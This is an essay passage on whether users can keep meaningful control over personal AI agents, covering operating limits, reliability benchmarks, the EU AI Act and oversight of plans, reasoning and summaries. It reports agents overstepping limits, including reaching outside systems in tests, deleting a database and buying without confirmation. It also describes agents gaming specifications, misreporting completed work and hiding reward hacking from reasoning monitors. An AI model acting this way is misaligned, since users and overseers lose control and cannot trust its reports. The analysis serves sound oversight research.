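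In *Advanced AI Assistants That Act on Our Behalf*, Milano and Nyholm (2024) question whether AI assistants that act on users' behalf are feasible, given basic ethical and legal requirements. They consider this more fundamental than the question Google DeepMind researchers had asked, which was what kind of AI assistants people want to see in the world. Apart from liability, the key issue they name is whether users can effectively transfer to an assistant some of their "agential powers", meaning their powers to act and decide.

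The law already treats some powers as transferable and others as personal. In England, an attorney can sell someone's house for them but cannot make their will. A transfer to a human representative also needs the representative's consent, and it is doubtful that software can consent in the relevant sense. This difficulty disappears if no transfer takes place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which a person acts, so on their view the agent's contract is the translator's own act. But that is plausible only if she really controls the agent.

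### The four properties, rewritten for an assistant

*Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply the standard to personal agents. One of the group, Cavalcante Siebert, had led the work that turned tracking and tracing into four properties for designers. The paper rewrites each property as a requirement for assistants that manage people's affairs.

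| Property of a system under meaningful human control | Requirement for a personal assistant |
|---|---|
| It has explicit operating limits, including moral ones, and keeps to them | The user knows which duties and prohibitions the assistant should follow |
| People and machine have compatible representations of the task and its context | The user can understand the assistant's course of action and ask about it |
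| People have the ability and authority to control the system | The user, or someone else, can observe its decisions and intervene if they think it necessary |
| Its actions link to people who are aware of their responsibility | The user receives information about the course the assistant is on and its consequences |

Some of the requirements are weaker than the properties. A car has to stay within its limits, but the first requirement is only that the user know what the limits are. The last requirement is to provide information instead of a link to a responsible person, and the user might receive that information without realising that she will have to answer for the result. Since the observer can be "someone else", the provider could do all the watching.

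Kuilman and colleagues were mainly concerned with whether anyone could build a system that met the requirements. They imagined an executive's human assistant, who manages the diary, answers some of the mail, arranges visas and occasionally buys a present for a colleague the executive forgot. A bad assistant needs so much supervision that the executive would be better off without one, while a good one frees the executive from worry and so from much of the checking that control ordinarily relies on. The group found the requirements hard to apply for reasons of duty (who sets the limits), idealisation (which of the user's wishes count) and personalisation (whose interests the assistant serves).

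### Who sets the limits

Someone has to write an assistant's operating limits, which state what it must and must not do. For a car, the setting suggests many of these limits, such as those on roads, weather, speed and traffic. A personal assistant may work in any setting its user has, and its appropriate duties change with the stakes. Someone trying out an agent for fun may be happy for it to take every short-term gain, but might object if it negotiated their next job that way and accepted a post with good pay and no prospects for advancement.

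Greed of this kind is a familiar problem in automated negotiation. If many agents bargain greedily, some users bear most of the costs, and the contracts together may be worth less than they could have been. Designers can build agents to take the general welfare into account, but such an agent may then have to negotiate with a greedy one. Kuilman and colleagues add that this design may also weaken responsibility, because a user could excuse a bad outcome by saying that her agent had acted for the greater good.

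War has rules that bind both sides, so a commander who spares civilians can at least demand that his enemy do the same. The translator has no such rules to rely on. If hers is the only agent that doesn't mislead publishers about rival offers, it may get her worse rates. She can set limits on her own agent, but only providers or legislators could set limits on how agents treat each other, so her control over that part of its conduct depends on their decisions.

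An agent also becomes a better target as it handles more of someone's affairs, because hackers and companies that profit from its use have more to gain by manipulating it. Kuilman and colleagues connect this with what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which people give up direct control over a task to do it more effectively and risk losing control of it altogether. Narrow operating limits reduce that risk, but they remove some of the convenience that makes people want an agent.

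### Which wishes count

An agent can act on what its principal wants now, or on what she would want if she had more time and knowledge. Her current wishes are uncertain, because what she says she wants may differ from what her behaviour suggests. Kuilman and colleagues call the second approach idealisation and see drawbacks in both.

An agent that copies the translator's present habits is fairly easy to understand, but it may keep her in routines that no longer suit her and miss changes in her preferences. An idealising agent may get better results, but its choices will be harder for her to follow because they depend on knowledge she lacks. She could question it until she understands, which would take up the time it was supposed to save. If she instead accepts a gap between its view of the situation and hers, she will find it harder to recognise when she should intervene. She may even approve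 a real mistake because she assumes the agent knows her better than she knows herself. At worst, the agent could sign a contract that is good for her but that she does not want.

The choice between these approaches depends on what control is for. Veluwenkamp's argument that tracking concerns normative reasons favours the idealising agent, since that agent tries to do what the facts support. If control is also supposed to protect the principal's say over her own life, her present wishes count regardless of how good they are, and she is entitled to translate a badly paid novel.

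OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and took a position between the two. The revised spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models also need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations the instructions do not cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes the aim as understanding what people want rather than following instructions word for word.

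The Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against both excessive literalism and second-guessing users. It says that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism. For example, a model can point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

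This is a sensible answer to the problem of idealisation. The model can use its estimate of the person's informed wishes to choose which questions to ask, while the person still decides. She can then see the considerations behind its advice, which makes the advice somewhat easier to understand.

But asking takes time and attention, and a principal delegates to save both. The angry email can wait an hour, but if a publisher wants an answer by noon and the translator has silenced her phone to finish a patent, the agent has to act on a prediction or let the offer lapse, deciding for her either way. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism, that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about difficult cases. The Spec is also partly an aspiration, since OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

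### Whose interests

Kuilman and colleagues use "personalisation" to mean the degree to which an assistant serves its own user rather than a group or everybody. They take the scale from the Google DeepMind report, which distinguishes personal, semi-personal and impersonal assistants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for AI that works for the good of all, which is close to the impersonal end.

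A personal assistant might leave flights out of its user's travel options because the interests of many other people outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. It may respond well to moral reasons and have a designer who accepts full responsibility for it. In the group's words, it may be under meaningful control, "but perhaps not under our own meaningful control". Meaningful human control requires that someone be in control, but that person need not be the user. This did little harm in the weapons debate, because designers, commanders and the state were on the same side. With a personal agent, the person without control can be the user it is supposed to represent.

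The degree of personalisation also affects who is to blame for an assistant's faults. The user is more plausibly to blame if she has shaped its behaviour over months, while the designer is more plausibly to blame if it treats everyone alike, having chosen a pattern that did not fit the situation. Personalisation also affects what the assistant treats as a change of mind, since an impersonal one might update its model of people's preferences only when the whole population shifts, or never.

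OpenAI rejected the impersonal approach in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow the chain of command, even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

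An agent built on these rules is loyal to its user by default, with some regard for others. Care, one of the Spec's five values, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms, which might restrain an agent from negotiating greedily. Users can now explicitly override the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects. Mowshowitz regretted this change, though it may make little practical difference.

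The companies behind an agent can also limit its loyalty to its user. If a company built the translator's agent on an OpenAI model and earned a commission on dictionary subscriptions, it could instruct the agent to steer her renewals, within the limits OpenAI set. She would nominally be the principal, but she would have less control over the agent than either company.

### Is there a standard to measure by?

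Kuilman and colleagues conclude that design requirements for personal assistants are hard to write because "there are simply no standards" by which to measure them. Nobody has settled what the assistants are for, in which settings they will work, or how far they should idealise and personalise, so nobody can specify their operating limits or the reasons they should track.

They also doubt that one standard could suit everyone. People differ in how much they understand, how much data they will share and how much they want to decide for themselves, so a requirement that fits the typical user might take control away from others. Even an improvement can leave some people worse off. For example, a person who enjoys washing clothes by hand gains nothing from a washing machine, and she loses something if everyone else's use of machines leaves her no time to wash by hand.

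Part of this argument is out of date. The group called its account of assistants speculative and said that the necessary information about their use was not yet available. People now delegate bookings, purchases and recurring online tasks to agents, so designers can observe much of what the group had to guess. But the trade-off between idealised wishes and comprehensible behaviour will remain, because designers cannot learn which wishes ought to count just by gathering more information about agents.

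The conclusion also infers too much from the breadth of the technology. No standard defines what every human assistant should do, yet employers control their assistants by giving instructions, limiting spending, asking what happened and dismissing those who disobey. "Autonomous weapon" is a broad category too, so the rolling text requires commanders to set limits for each use. A standard for personal agents could likewise leave the choice of limits to the principal and specify only what she must be able to do with them.

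*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) proposes that delegation to an agent is legitimate if the user has authorised it, its scope is bounded, she can reconstruct what the agent did and why, she can contest and revise its actions, and the delegation preserves her practical capacity to supervise and judge. Each condition comes with a question for assessors, observable indicators and a typical failure. For bounded scope, the indicators include spending limits and rules about when the agent must ask, and the failure is delegated activity that expands beyond what the user first understood or authorised.

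Most of these conditions resemble the four criteria from the weapons debate, but two go further. First, authorisation must come from the user herself, not from default settings or broad consent to a platform's terms. This excludes cases in which only the provider is in control. Second, delegation must preserve her capacities over the years. A translator who has not negotiated a rate since 2026 may no longer recognise a bad one. The evidence that this happens with agents is still limited. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools tended to show weaker critical thinking, but the survey did not study delegation to agents and cannot show which came first.

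Mateescu's conditions show that a standard is possible. They indicate that an agent should have a spending limit but do not set its size, and Mateescu explicitly does not want to reduce legitimacy to a simple metric. Kuilman and colleagues are therefore right about measurement, but in a narrower sense than they intended. An assessor could establish that the translator's agent has no spending limit and that this is a defect. If the agent has a limit of €2,000 a month, only the translator can judge whether that is too high.

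### The private user in Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements overlap considerably with the criteria of understanding and intervention.

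However, the Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams. Sorting mail and signing translation contracts are not listed as high-risk uses. Classification depends largely on the provider's intended purpose for the system, so Article 14 probably won't apply to a general-purpose agent if its provider excludes the high-risk uses.

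The Act also assumes that the user is an organisation. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The exemption spares private users duties that few of them could meet, but Article 14 allows a provider to secure oversight partly through measures that the deployer carries out. A private user has no duty to carry out those measures, so only the safeguards built into the product would protect her.

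The translator is using the agent professionally when it negotiates with a publisher. If it were a high-risk system, she would have to assign its oversight to a competent and trained person, who could only be herself. When the same agent books her holiday an hour later, the use is personal and the duty no longer applies, although her bank account and her understanding of the software are the same.

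The stated purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is close to the purpose of control in war, since it mainly protects the people a system acts on. It does not directly address whether an agent runs its user's life as she wishes. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes access to self-employment, so it may well cover a publisher's program for choosing freelancers. Someone at the publisher would then have to oversee the program that rejects the translator, but no one would have a comparable duty to oversee the agent that turns down work in her name.

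## Predictability and limits on what the agent may do

In the weapons debate, meaningful human control requires that people can predict at least what kind of thing a machine will do and can keep it within operating limits. The translator delegates to her agent so that she does not have to think through everything it does. How predictable the agent should be to her depends on which part of its behaviour she is trying to predict.

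### Moves, results and rules

A principal might want to predict each action the agent takes, the outcome it reaches, or the bounds within which its actions fall. In chess, for example, a club player facing a grandmaster cannot predict her moves, because anyone who could would play as well as she does. He can predict that he will lose, and he knows, without any insight into her plans, that her bishops will move only diagonally.

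A good agent is unpredictable in the same way as the grandmaster. If the translator could predict which rate her agent would propose to which publisher, and how it would answer a refusal, she would already have done most of the negotiating. Requiring users to predict an agent's every action is therefore reasonable only for routine acts, such as renewing a subscription.

Predicting the outcome is more useful, but it is unusually easy in chess. Both players agree on what counts as winning, the grandmaster wants to win, and her advantage is large enough that she almost always does. The translator has no such definition of a good year, and her agent may be pursuing something slightly different from what she wants.

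Agents do not yet succeed dependably, even at tasks where success is easy to define. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) compared 16 frontier models on a purchasing task against a simple fixed buying rule that earned $6,412 a quarter. Over 859 runs, only three models beat the rule on average, and none beat it in every run. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, and the worst lost $8,667. The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their next purchases. In quarters when customers or suppliers could react to events, the models attributed falling orders to their own shortfalls in 21.4% of runs, but protected all their customer accounts within three days in only 3.7%.

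Predicting the limits of an agent's behavior requires the least knowledge of the agent. The chess player needs to know only the rules, and the translator only what her agent can do with her accounts. The weapons texts also mostly require this kind of prediction.

### From target areas to counterparties

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot predict exactly what it will hit, or when or where. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), this is because the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The law still requires a judgement about each attack, so the ICRC concludes that commanders must assess every possible strike in advance. They must consider the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, including any changes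 they can reasonably foresee. This is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

Militaries already limit autonomous weapons in this way to some extent. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many are fixed in place, and people supervise almost all of them in real time. A commander can't predict when a ship's defensive gun will next fire, because that depends on when a missile arrives, but the gun's limits are narrow enough for the commander to judge what it might hit.

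The four limits in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS each have a rough equivalent for a personal agent.

| Limit on a weapon | Limit on an agent | Example for the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Types of action | It may pay invoices and renew subscriptions, but not sign contracts |
| Area | Counterparties | It may pay only suppliers she has paid before |
| Duration | Time | Its authority to pay ends on Friday evening unless she renews it |
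| Number of engagements | Number of acts | It may make at most 40 payments a day |
| Size of the warhead | Sums | It may pay at most €200 at a time |

The draft's list does not include the size of the warhead, which an army decides when it chooses the munition. Of the limits matched here, area and counterparties correspond least closely. A commander picks an area partly because no civilians are in it, much as the translator would pick a list of suppliers partly because no fraudsters are on it.

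For a personal agent, the limit on types of action probably matters most, because limits on sums and numbers do not work well for promises. A cap on payments limits what leaves the translator's account, but a contract for €150 of work can contain a liability clause that exposes her to far more. An email involves no payment but can lose her a client. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, counts reversibility among the characteristics that should determine how people delegate a task. It recommends stricter safeguards for acts with lasting effects, such as executing a trade or sending an external email, than for drafting the same email. By that test, the translator could let her agent draft freely and restrict what it sends.

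Like Article 36, the ICRC wants a ban on weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, even under tight limits. It is especially concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation. A personal agent that kept notes on past jobs and adjusted to them would fail a strict version of this test, though adjusting this way is much of what makes an agent useful.

### The worst week and the likely week

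Limits on sums and numbers let a principal calculate the most she could lose. Suppose the translator's agent may make 40 payments a day of up to €200 each. That is a lot for a translator, but agents have begun to buy data one request at a time, sometimes for less than a cent. Her exposure over a week is

40 payments × €200 × 7 days = €56,000.

If she also caps the daily total at €500, it is

€500 × 7 days = €3,500.

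The €200 limit on each payment achieves little by itself, because the agent can make the same payment again and again. The daily cap reduces the exposure to a sixteenth of what it would otherwise be. Both limits apply whether the agent misreads an invoice, pays a fraudulent supplier or has the wrong priorities, so the translator can rely on the calculation without knowing how good her agent is.

The cap also restricts legitimate spending. Forty payments within a €500 total can average at most €12.50 each, so on a day with one large invoice the agent may have to leave the others unpaid.

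Her exposure is the worst case. To work out how often something will go wrong, she needs an error rate. If the agent gets each action wrong with probability *p*, and errors are independent of each other, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent that takes 40 actions a day with an error rate of 0.5% has about an 18% chance of making at least one error in a day. Over a week of 280 actions, the chance is about 75%, with an average of 1.4 errors. For the weekly chance to fall below 5%, the error rate would have to be no more than about one in 5,500 actions.

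Errors are often not independent. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoice format will probably misread the next invoice from the same supplier. If errors always came in runs of ten, at the same average rate, only about 13% of weeks would contain any, but each of those weeks would contain at least ten. The translator might see two good months and conclude that the agent was safe. A cap on the daily total helps more when errors come in runs than when they are independent, because it stops a run partway through.

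### How consistently agents behave

The calculation needs a realistic error rate, which a single test cannot provide. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

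Much of that drop probably comes from repetition alone, since a 97% chance of success on each of four independent attempts gives an 89% chance of succeeding on all four. The questions were also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built them from ones that at least one model had got wrong. But each question needed only one answer, whereas an agent has to get a series of steps right.

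In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking. Each agent attempted every task 20 times. A simulated customer answered the agent's questions, and software then checked the company's records, failing any attempt in which the agent had made a wrong or extra change or missed a required one. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time.

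Opus 5's results are more encouraging for prediction than they look. It must have been dependable on nearly half the tasks, because with a 66.5% chance on every task it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. On the rest, it succeeded in about 36% of attempts. A principal who knew which tasks were in the dependable half could delegate those and keep the others. Kimi K3's successes were spread more widely across tasks, so its record on a task was a less reliable guide to its next attempt.

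Success also varied with the kind of work. Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts at retail tasks but only 50% at travel bookings, so its record with refunds would be a poor reason to let it change reservations. Li and colleagues found that most failed attempts, 80% on average across models, came from trouble with tools. The agents did not recover from an error message or a failed lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the step had succeeded. In another 10%, the agent changed a record wrongly, in some cases while reporting success. The translator would find these wrong changes hardest to notice, because she reads only the agent's summary at lunch. They were rarer in the strongest models, making up about 2% of failures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

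*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 tasks in which they used a digital currency to buy information from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Other models overpaid or paid twice. Agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for money they had already paid.

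These are good results for the best models, but 80 tasks are too few to show that an error rate is as low as 0.5%. A model with no money errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7% per task, at the 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 0.5% would take about 600 tasks without an error. Chen and colleagues also ran each task only once per model, so their results do not show whether a model would pass the same task again. They work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway through which the models ran.

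Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the repeat charge on all nine occasions and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on all nine, so both were perfectly consistent. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that fails the same way on every task is consistent but entirely unreliable. Still, a principal can deal with a consistent fault more easily than an erratic one. Once she knows that the agent pays duplicate charges, she can have software compare each charge with past receipts before it is paid, which is one of the checks that Chen and colleagues recommend.

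Consistency can also concern the way an agent works as well as its results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two sets, one of general assistance and one of airline customer service. They scored the consistency of outcomes as the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²,

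where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five give only 0.36. Scores were low for every model, and overall reliability had improved only a little over two years in which accuracy rose a great deal.

The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in varying order, and the larger models were often less consistent than the smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, which would make them like the grandmaster, whose moves are hard to predict because she sees more good ones. Models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, which is harder to excuse. The translator could get a different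 result by writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" differently, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Confidence matched the average success rate more closely in recent models than in earlier ones. On the general assistance tasks, however, the models had not become noticeably better at giving successful attempts higher confidence than failed ones. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, its confidence doesn't help its principal decide which tasks to check.

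### Limits in words and limits in software

A principal can set a limit by telling the agent about it or by having something outside the agent enforce it. The translator could write "never spend more than €500 a day" in her instructions, or she could give the agent a payment card that her bank limits to €500 a day. The instruction works only if the agent remembers it, interprets it as she meant it and follows it, whereas the bank enforces the card's limit whatever the agent does.

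Agents have ignored limits stated in words. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

A more serious example came from security tests. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had acted outside the intended setting and reached other organisations' systems. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The instructions also didn't define which systems the exercise covered. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and kept pursuing the task. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the models had been isolated as intended. It considers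 such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and says isolation can only be one of several safeguards, because a model should behave well when the others fail.

Telling an agent "You have no internet access" describes a limit without imposing one. If the description is wrong, nothing limits the agent's internet access, and the agent falsely believes it has none. The translator would make the same mistake if she told her agent that it could reach only her business account, although her bank had linked her savings to the same login.

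Instructions still have an effect. One of the models in the incidents proceeded considerably less often when Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised its actions. Some limits can only be put into words. A bank can check a sum, a payee, a date and a count, but not whether a job would annoy the translator's oldest client, so her most personal limits depend on the agent's judgement.

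Software can enforce more limits on an agent that acts through structured requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, explains that such a request names an operation and its details, so the service receiving it can identify the caller, check the request against a rule and record it. This is harder when an agent clicks through a website as a person would. Zhu and Cai note that a narrow agent with good checks may be easier to verify than a stronger general one working through a screen, and they propose widening an agent's scope only where the evidence supports it.

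An enforced limit also has to cover every way the agent could get the same result. If the translator's agent cannot pay an invoice from her bank account, it might still email her bookkeeper and ask him to pay it. The agent also must not be able to change the limit. Many banks let customers raise a limit online by entering a code sent by email or text. The translator's agent reads her email, so if her bank sends the code there, the agent could raise its own limit. She can prevent this by having the code sent to a phone the agent cannot access.

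*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers run an agent repeatedly and count both the prohibited actions it attempts and those the system blocks, to find out how much the agent depends on its limits. Two agents may never have exceeded a €500 limit, one because it never tried and the other because the bank refused its attempts every night. Their principals have lost the same amount so far, but the second agent poses the greater risk if the limit fails.

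### Limits on a more capable agent

More capable agents tend to make fewer errors. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks in which Chen and colleagues set traps, while the weaker GPT-6 Luna passed two. If accidents were the only concern, the translator could loosen her limits as the agents improved.

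The limits also have to hold when an agent reaches its goal in a way the principal did not foresee. Tomašev and colleagues describe specification gaming, in which a system exploits loopholes in a stated objective to score well while defeating its designers' purpose. An agent can exploit loopholes in its operating limits in the same way. An agent told to pay no more than €200 at a time could split a €600 invoice into three payments. One that may not sign contracts could accept an offer by email, which is also binding in many countries. One that has spent its €500 budget could offer a supplier a free translation instead of money. A weaker agent would probably give up or ask, while a more capable one finds more of these workarounds. It need not have bad intentions, since each workaround may look like good service.

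A list of forbidden acts leaves open whatever its author did not think of, and a more capable agent will find more of these gaps. Software that refuses everything except a list of permitted acts is a stronger limit, but the agent can still do a lot if one of those acts is sending email, because an email can contain almost any promise.

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous in its context, and to question it or ask a person to verify it. Such an agent would ask before splitting the invoice. But the translator would then rely on the agent's judgement about when to ask, and a limit was supposed to protect her when that judgement was wrong.

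Principals also lose more from tight limits as their agents improve. The translator loses little from a €500 cap if her agent is mediocre, but she could lose a good deal if the agent could have bought a rival's client list, or a year of software at half price, before the offer ended. Tomašev and colleagues note that rigorous monitoring and assurance can make an AI agent more expensive than a human delegate for tasks with serious consequences. A principal who sees these costs every week and may never see a disaster has a steady incentive to loosen the limits.

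Suppose her agent's error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and she then lets it make 400 payments a day instead of 40. The chance of at least one error in a day is still about 18%. At €200 a payment, the amount at risk each day rises from €8,000 to €80,000. A daily cap of €500 would still limit that amount, but the 400 payments could then average no more than €1.25 each.

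## What the principal must understand

Operating limits give the translator some protection even if she knows little about her agent. But to decide which limits to set, when to loosen them and whether to accept what the agent brings her, she needs to understand something about it. A standard could require several kinds of understanding, some of which are far easier for a private person to acquire than others.

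### From inner workings to consequences

The strictest standard would require people to know how a system works inside. Others would require them to know what it can and cannot do, why it took a particular action, or what will follow from that action. The weapons drafts cover all of these except the inner workings. They include a weapon's capabilities and limitations and its anticipated effects, and the July 2026 version also requires that the weapon be explainable, which comes closest to requiring reasons for a particular action.

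The translator loses little by not understanding her agent's inner workings. Even the engineers who train a large language model generally cannot explain how its billions of numerical weights produce a given answer, and she trusts her accountant without knowing how his brain works.

The principal can learn about her agent's abilities from the provider's documentation, published tests and her own experience. That knowledge is patchy, because an agent that handles refunds well may be poor at travel bookings, and it goes out of date whenever the provider changes the model.

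She can foresee some consequences better than any agent. For example, she knows that the publisher's editor used to work for her oldest client and will probably mention the new contract to him. But she doesn't know how a court would read the contract's indemnity clause.

Reasons are the hardest, because almost everything she can find out about why the agent acted comes from the agent.

### Plans and explanations

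Many agents state a plan before they start, so the principal can object before anything has happened. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined plans in 5,851 recorded sessions of software developers working with coding agents. They compared what the agent said it would do, the log of what it did, and its final report. The log is independent of the other two because the surrounding software records it, rather than the agent.

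Researchers could compare a stated plan with a log in only 2,646 sessions. In 535 sessions the agent produced both a formal task list and prose plans, and the two agreed poorly, scoring 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An agent typically writes the task list early, in the user's terms, and the prose plans later, after it has read the code. A principal who approves the task list has therefore not seen the plan the agent later follows.

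An explanation given alongside the work can mislead in a different way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read a description of every step. They still got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Another task was to have a pizza put in an online cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

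The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the tasks were small, and participants in at least the first study worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents.

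People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been "reasonable". Looking at the process is a sensible way to judge competence, but a competent person can still make a mistake, such as putting the wrong date on a contract. The second study tested three summaries, and participants found the fewest errors with the flowchart of the agent's process.

### Written reasoning

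Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like better evidence than a later explanation because the model produces it while working on the problem, not to satisfy a user. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had a second language model read the reasoning of o3-mini, a frontier model at the time, as it worked on programming tasks. They were looking for shortcuts known as reward hacking or specification gaming. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, and a weaker model, GPT-4o, could do the reading.

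Penalising a model in training whenever it writes about taking a shortcut may make it mention shortcuts less without making it take fewer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which this kind of pressure reached the model's reasoning. According to a passage of the report reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

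If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and the training doesn't favor either one.

Even at the end, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning. Finding a shortcut there is therefore good evidence that the model took it, but finding none is only weak evidence that it took none. How weak depends on the model's training, which the translator cannot inspect.

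The principal may not see the agent's reasoning at all. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any. Its median length was 40 characters, and they took it to be a summary of the full reasoning. Tomašev and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state.

### Summaries and receipts

The translator mostly relies on the summary she reads at lunch. In the coding sessions, the agent's final report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Both figures were much the same whether or not the developer later had to correct the work, so a report that left out a lot did not indicate that the work needed correcting.

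Most of an agent's actions are dull, but 1,148 of the 355,942 recorded actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting whole folders. A good summary would include all of those and could skip almost everything else. The study did not measure whether the reports did this.

It did find that the further the work departed from the original plan, the more closely the reports resembled that plan. If the translator approved a plan to ask the publisher for a higher rate and the agent then dropped the request, she would be relying on the summary most when it was most likely to describe the plan instead of what the agent did.

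Agents also misreport their own checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or about 54% of all runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files.

The remedy is evidence from outside the agent. Zhu and Cai call a system verifiable when people can check its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects using evidence other than the model's account. They want these checks to compare the state of the world with the delegated goal. The translator can check her bank statement, the publisher's copy of the contract and her sent mail.

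She has to get this evidence herself. If the agent fetches the bank statement and tells her what is in it, she is still relying on the agent's account. A second AI system that reads the same faulty data may repeat the first one's mistake. In another study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. Both the agent and its checker could miss that a bank feed is showing yesterday's balance.

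Links to sources can fail too. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents, describes an agent that sorts results by price and filters them by location. A user who follows its link may see the page without those settings and have to redo the search to verify the answer. Offering the complete record instead can overwhelm ordinary users.

Receipts record what an agent did, but it can also do harm by failing to act. If the translator's agent classes a small press's enquiry as spam, there will be no payment, contract or reply for her to find.

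### When checking is easier than doing

A Sudoku can take half an hour to solve but a minute to check, because the checker only has to confirm that every row, column and block contains each digit once. Checking is easy when the answer can be tested without knowing how anyone found it. A principal who understands the result may then not need to understand the reasons behind it.
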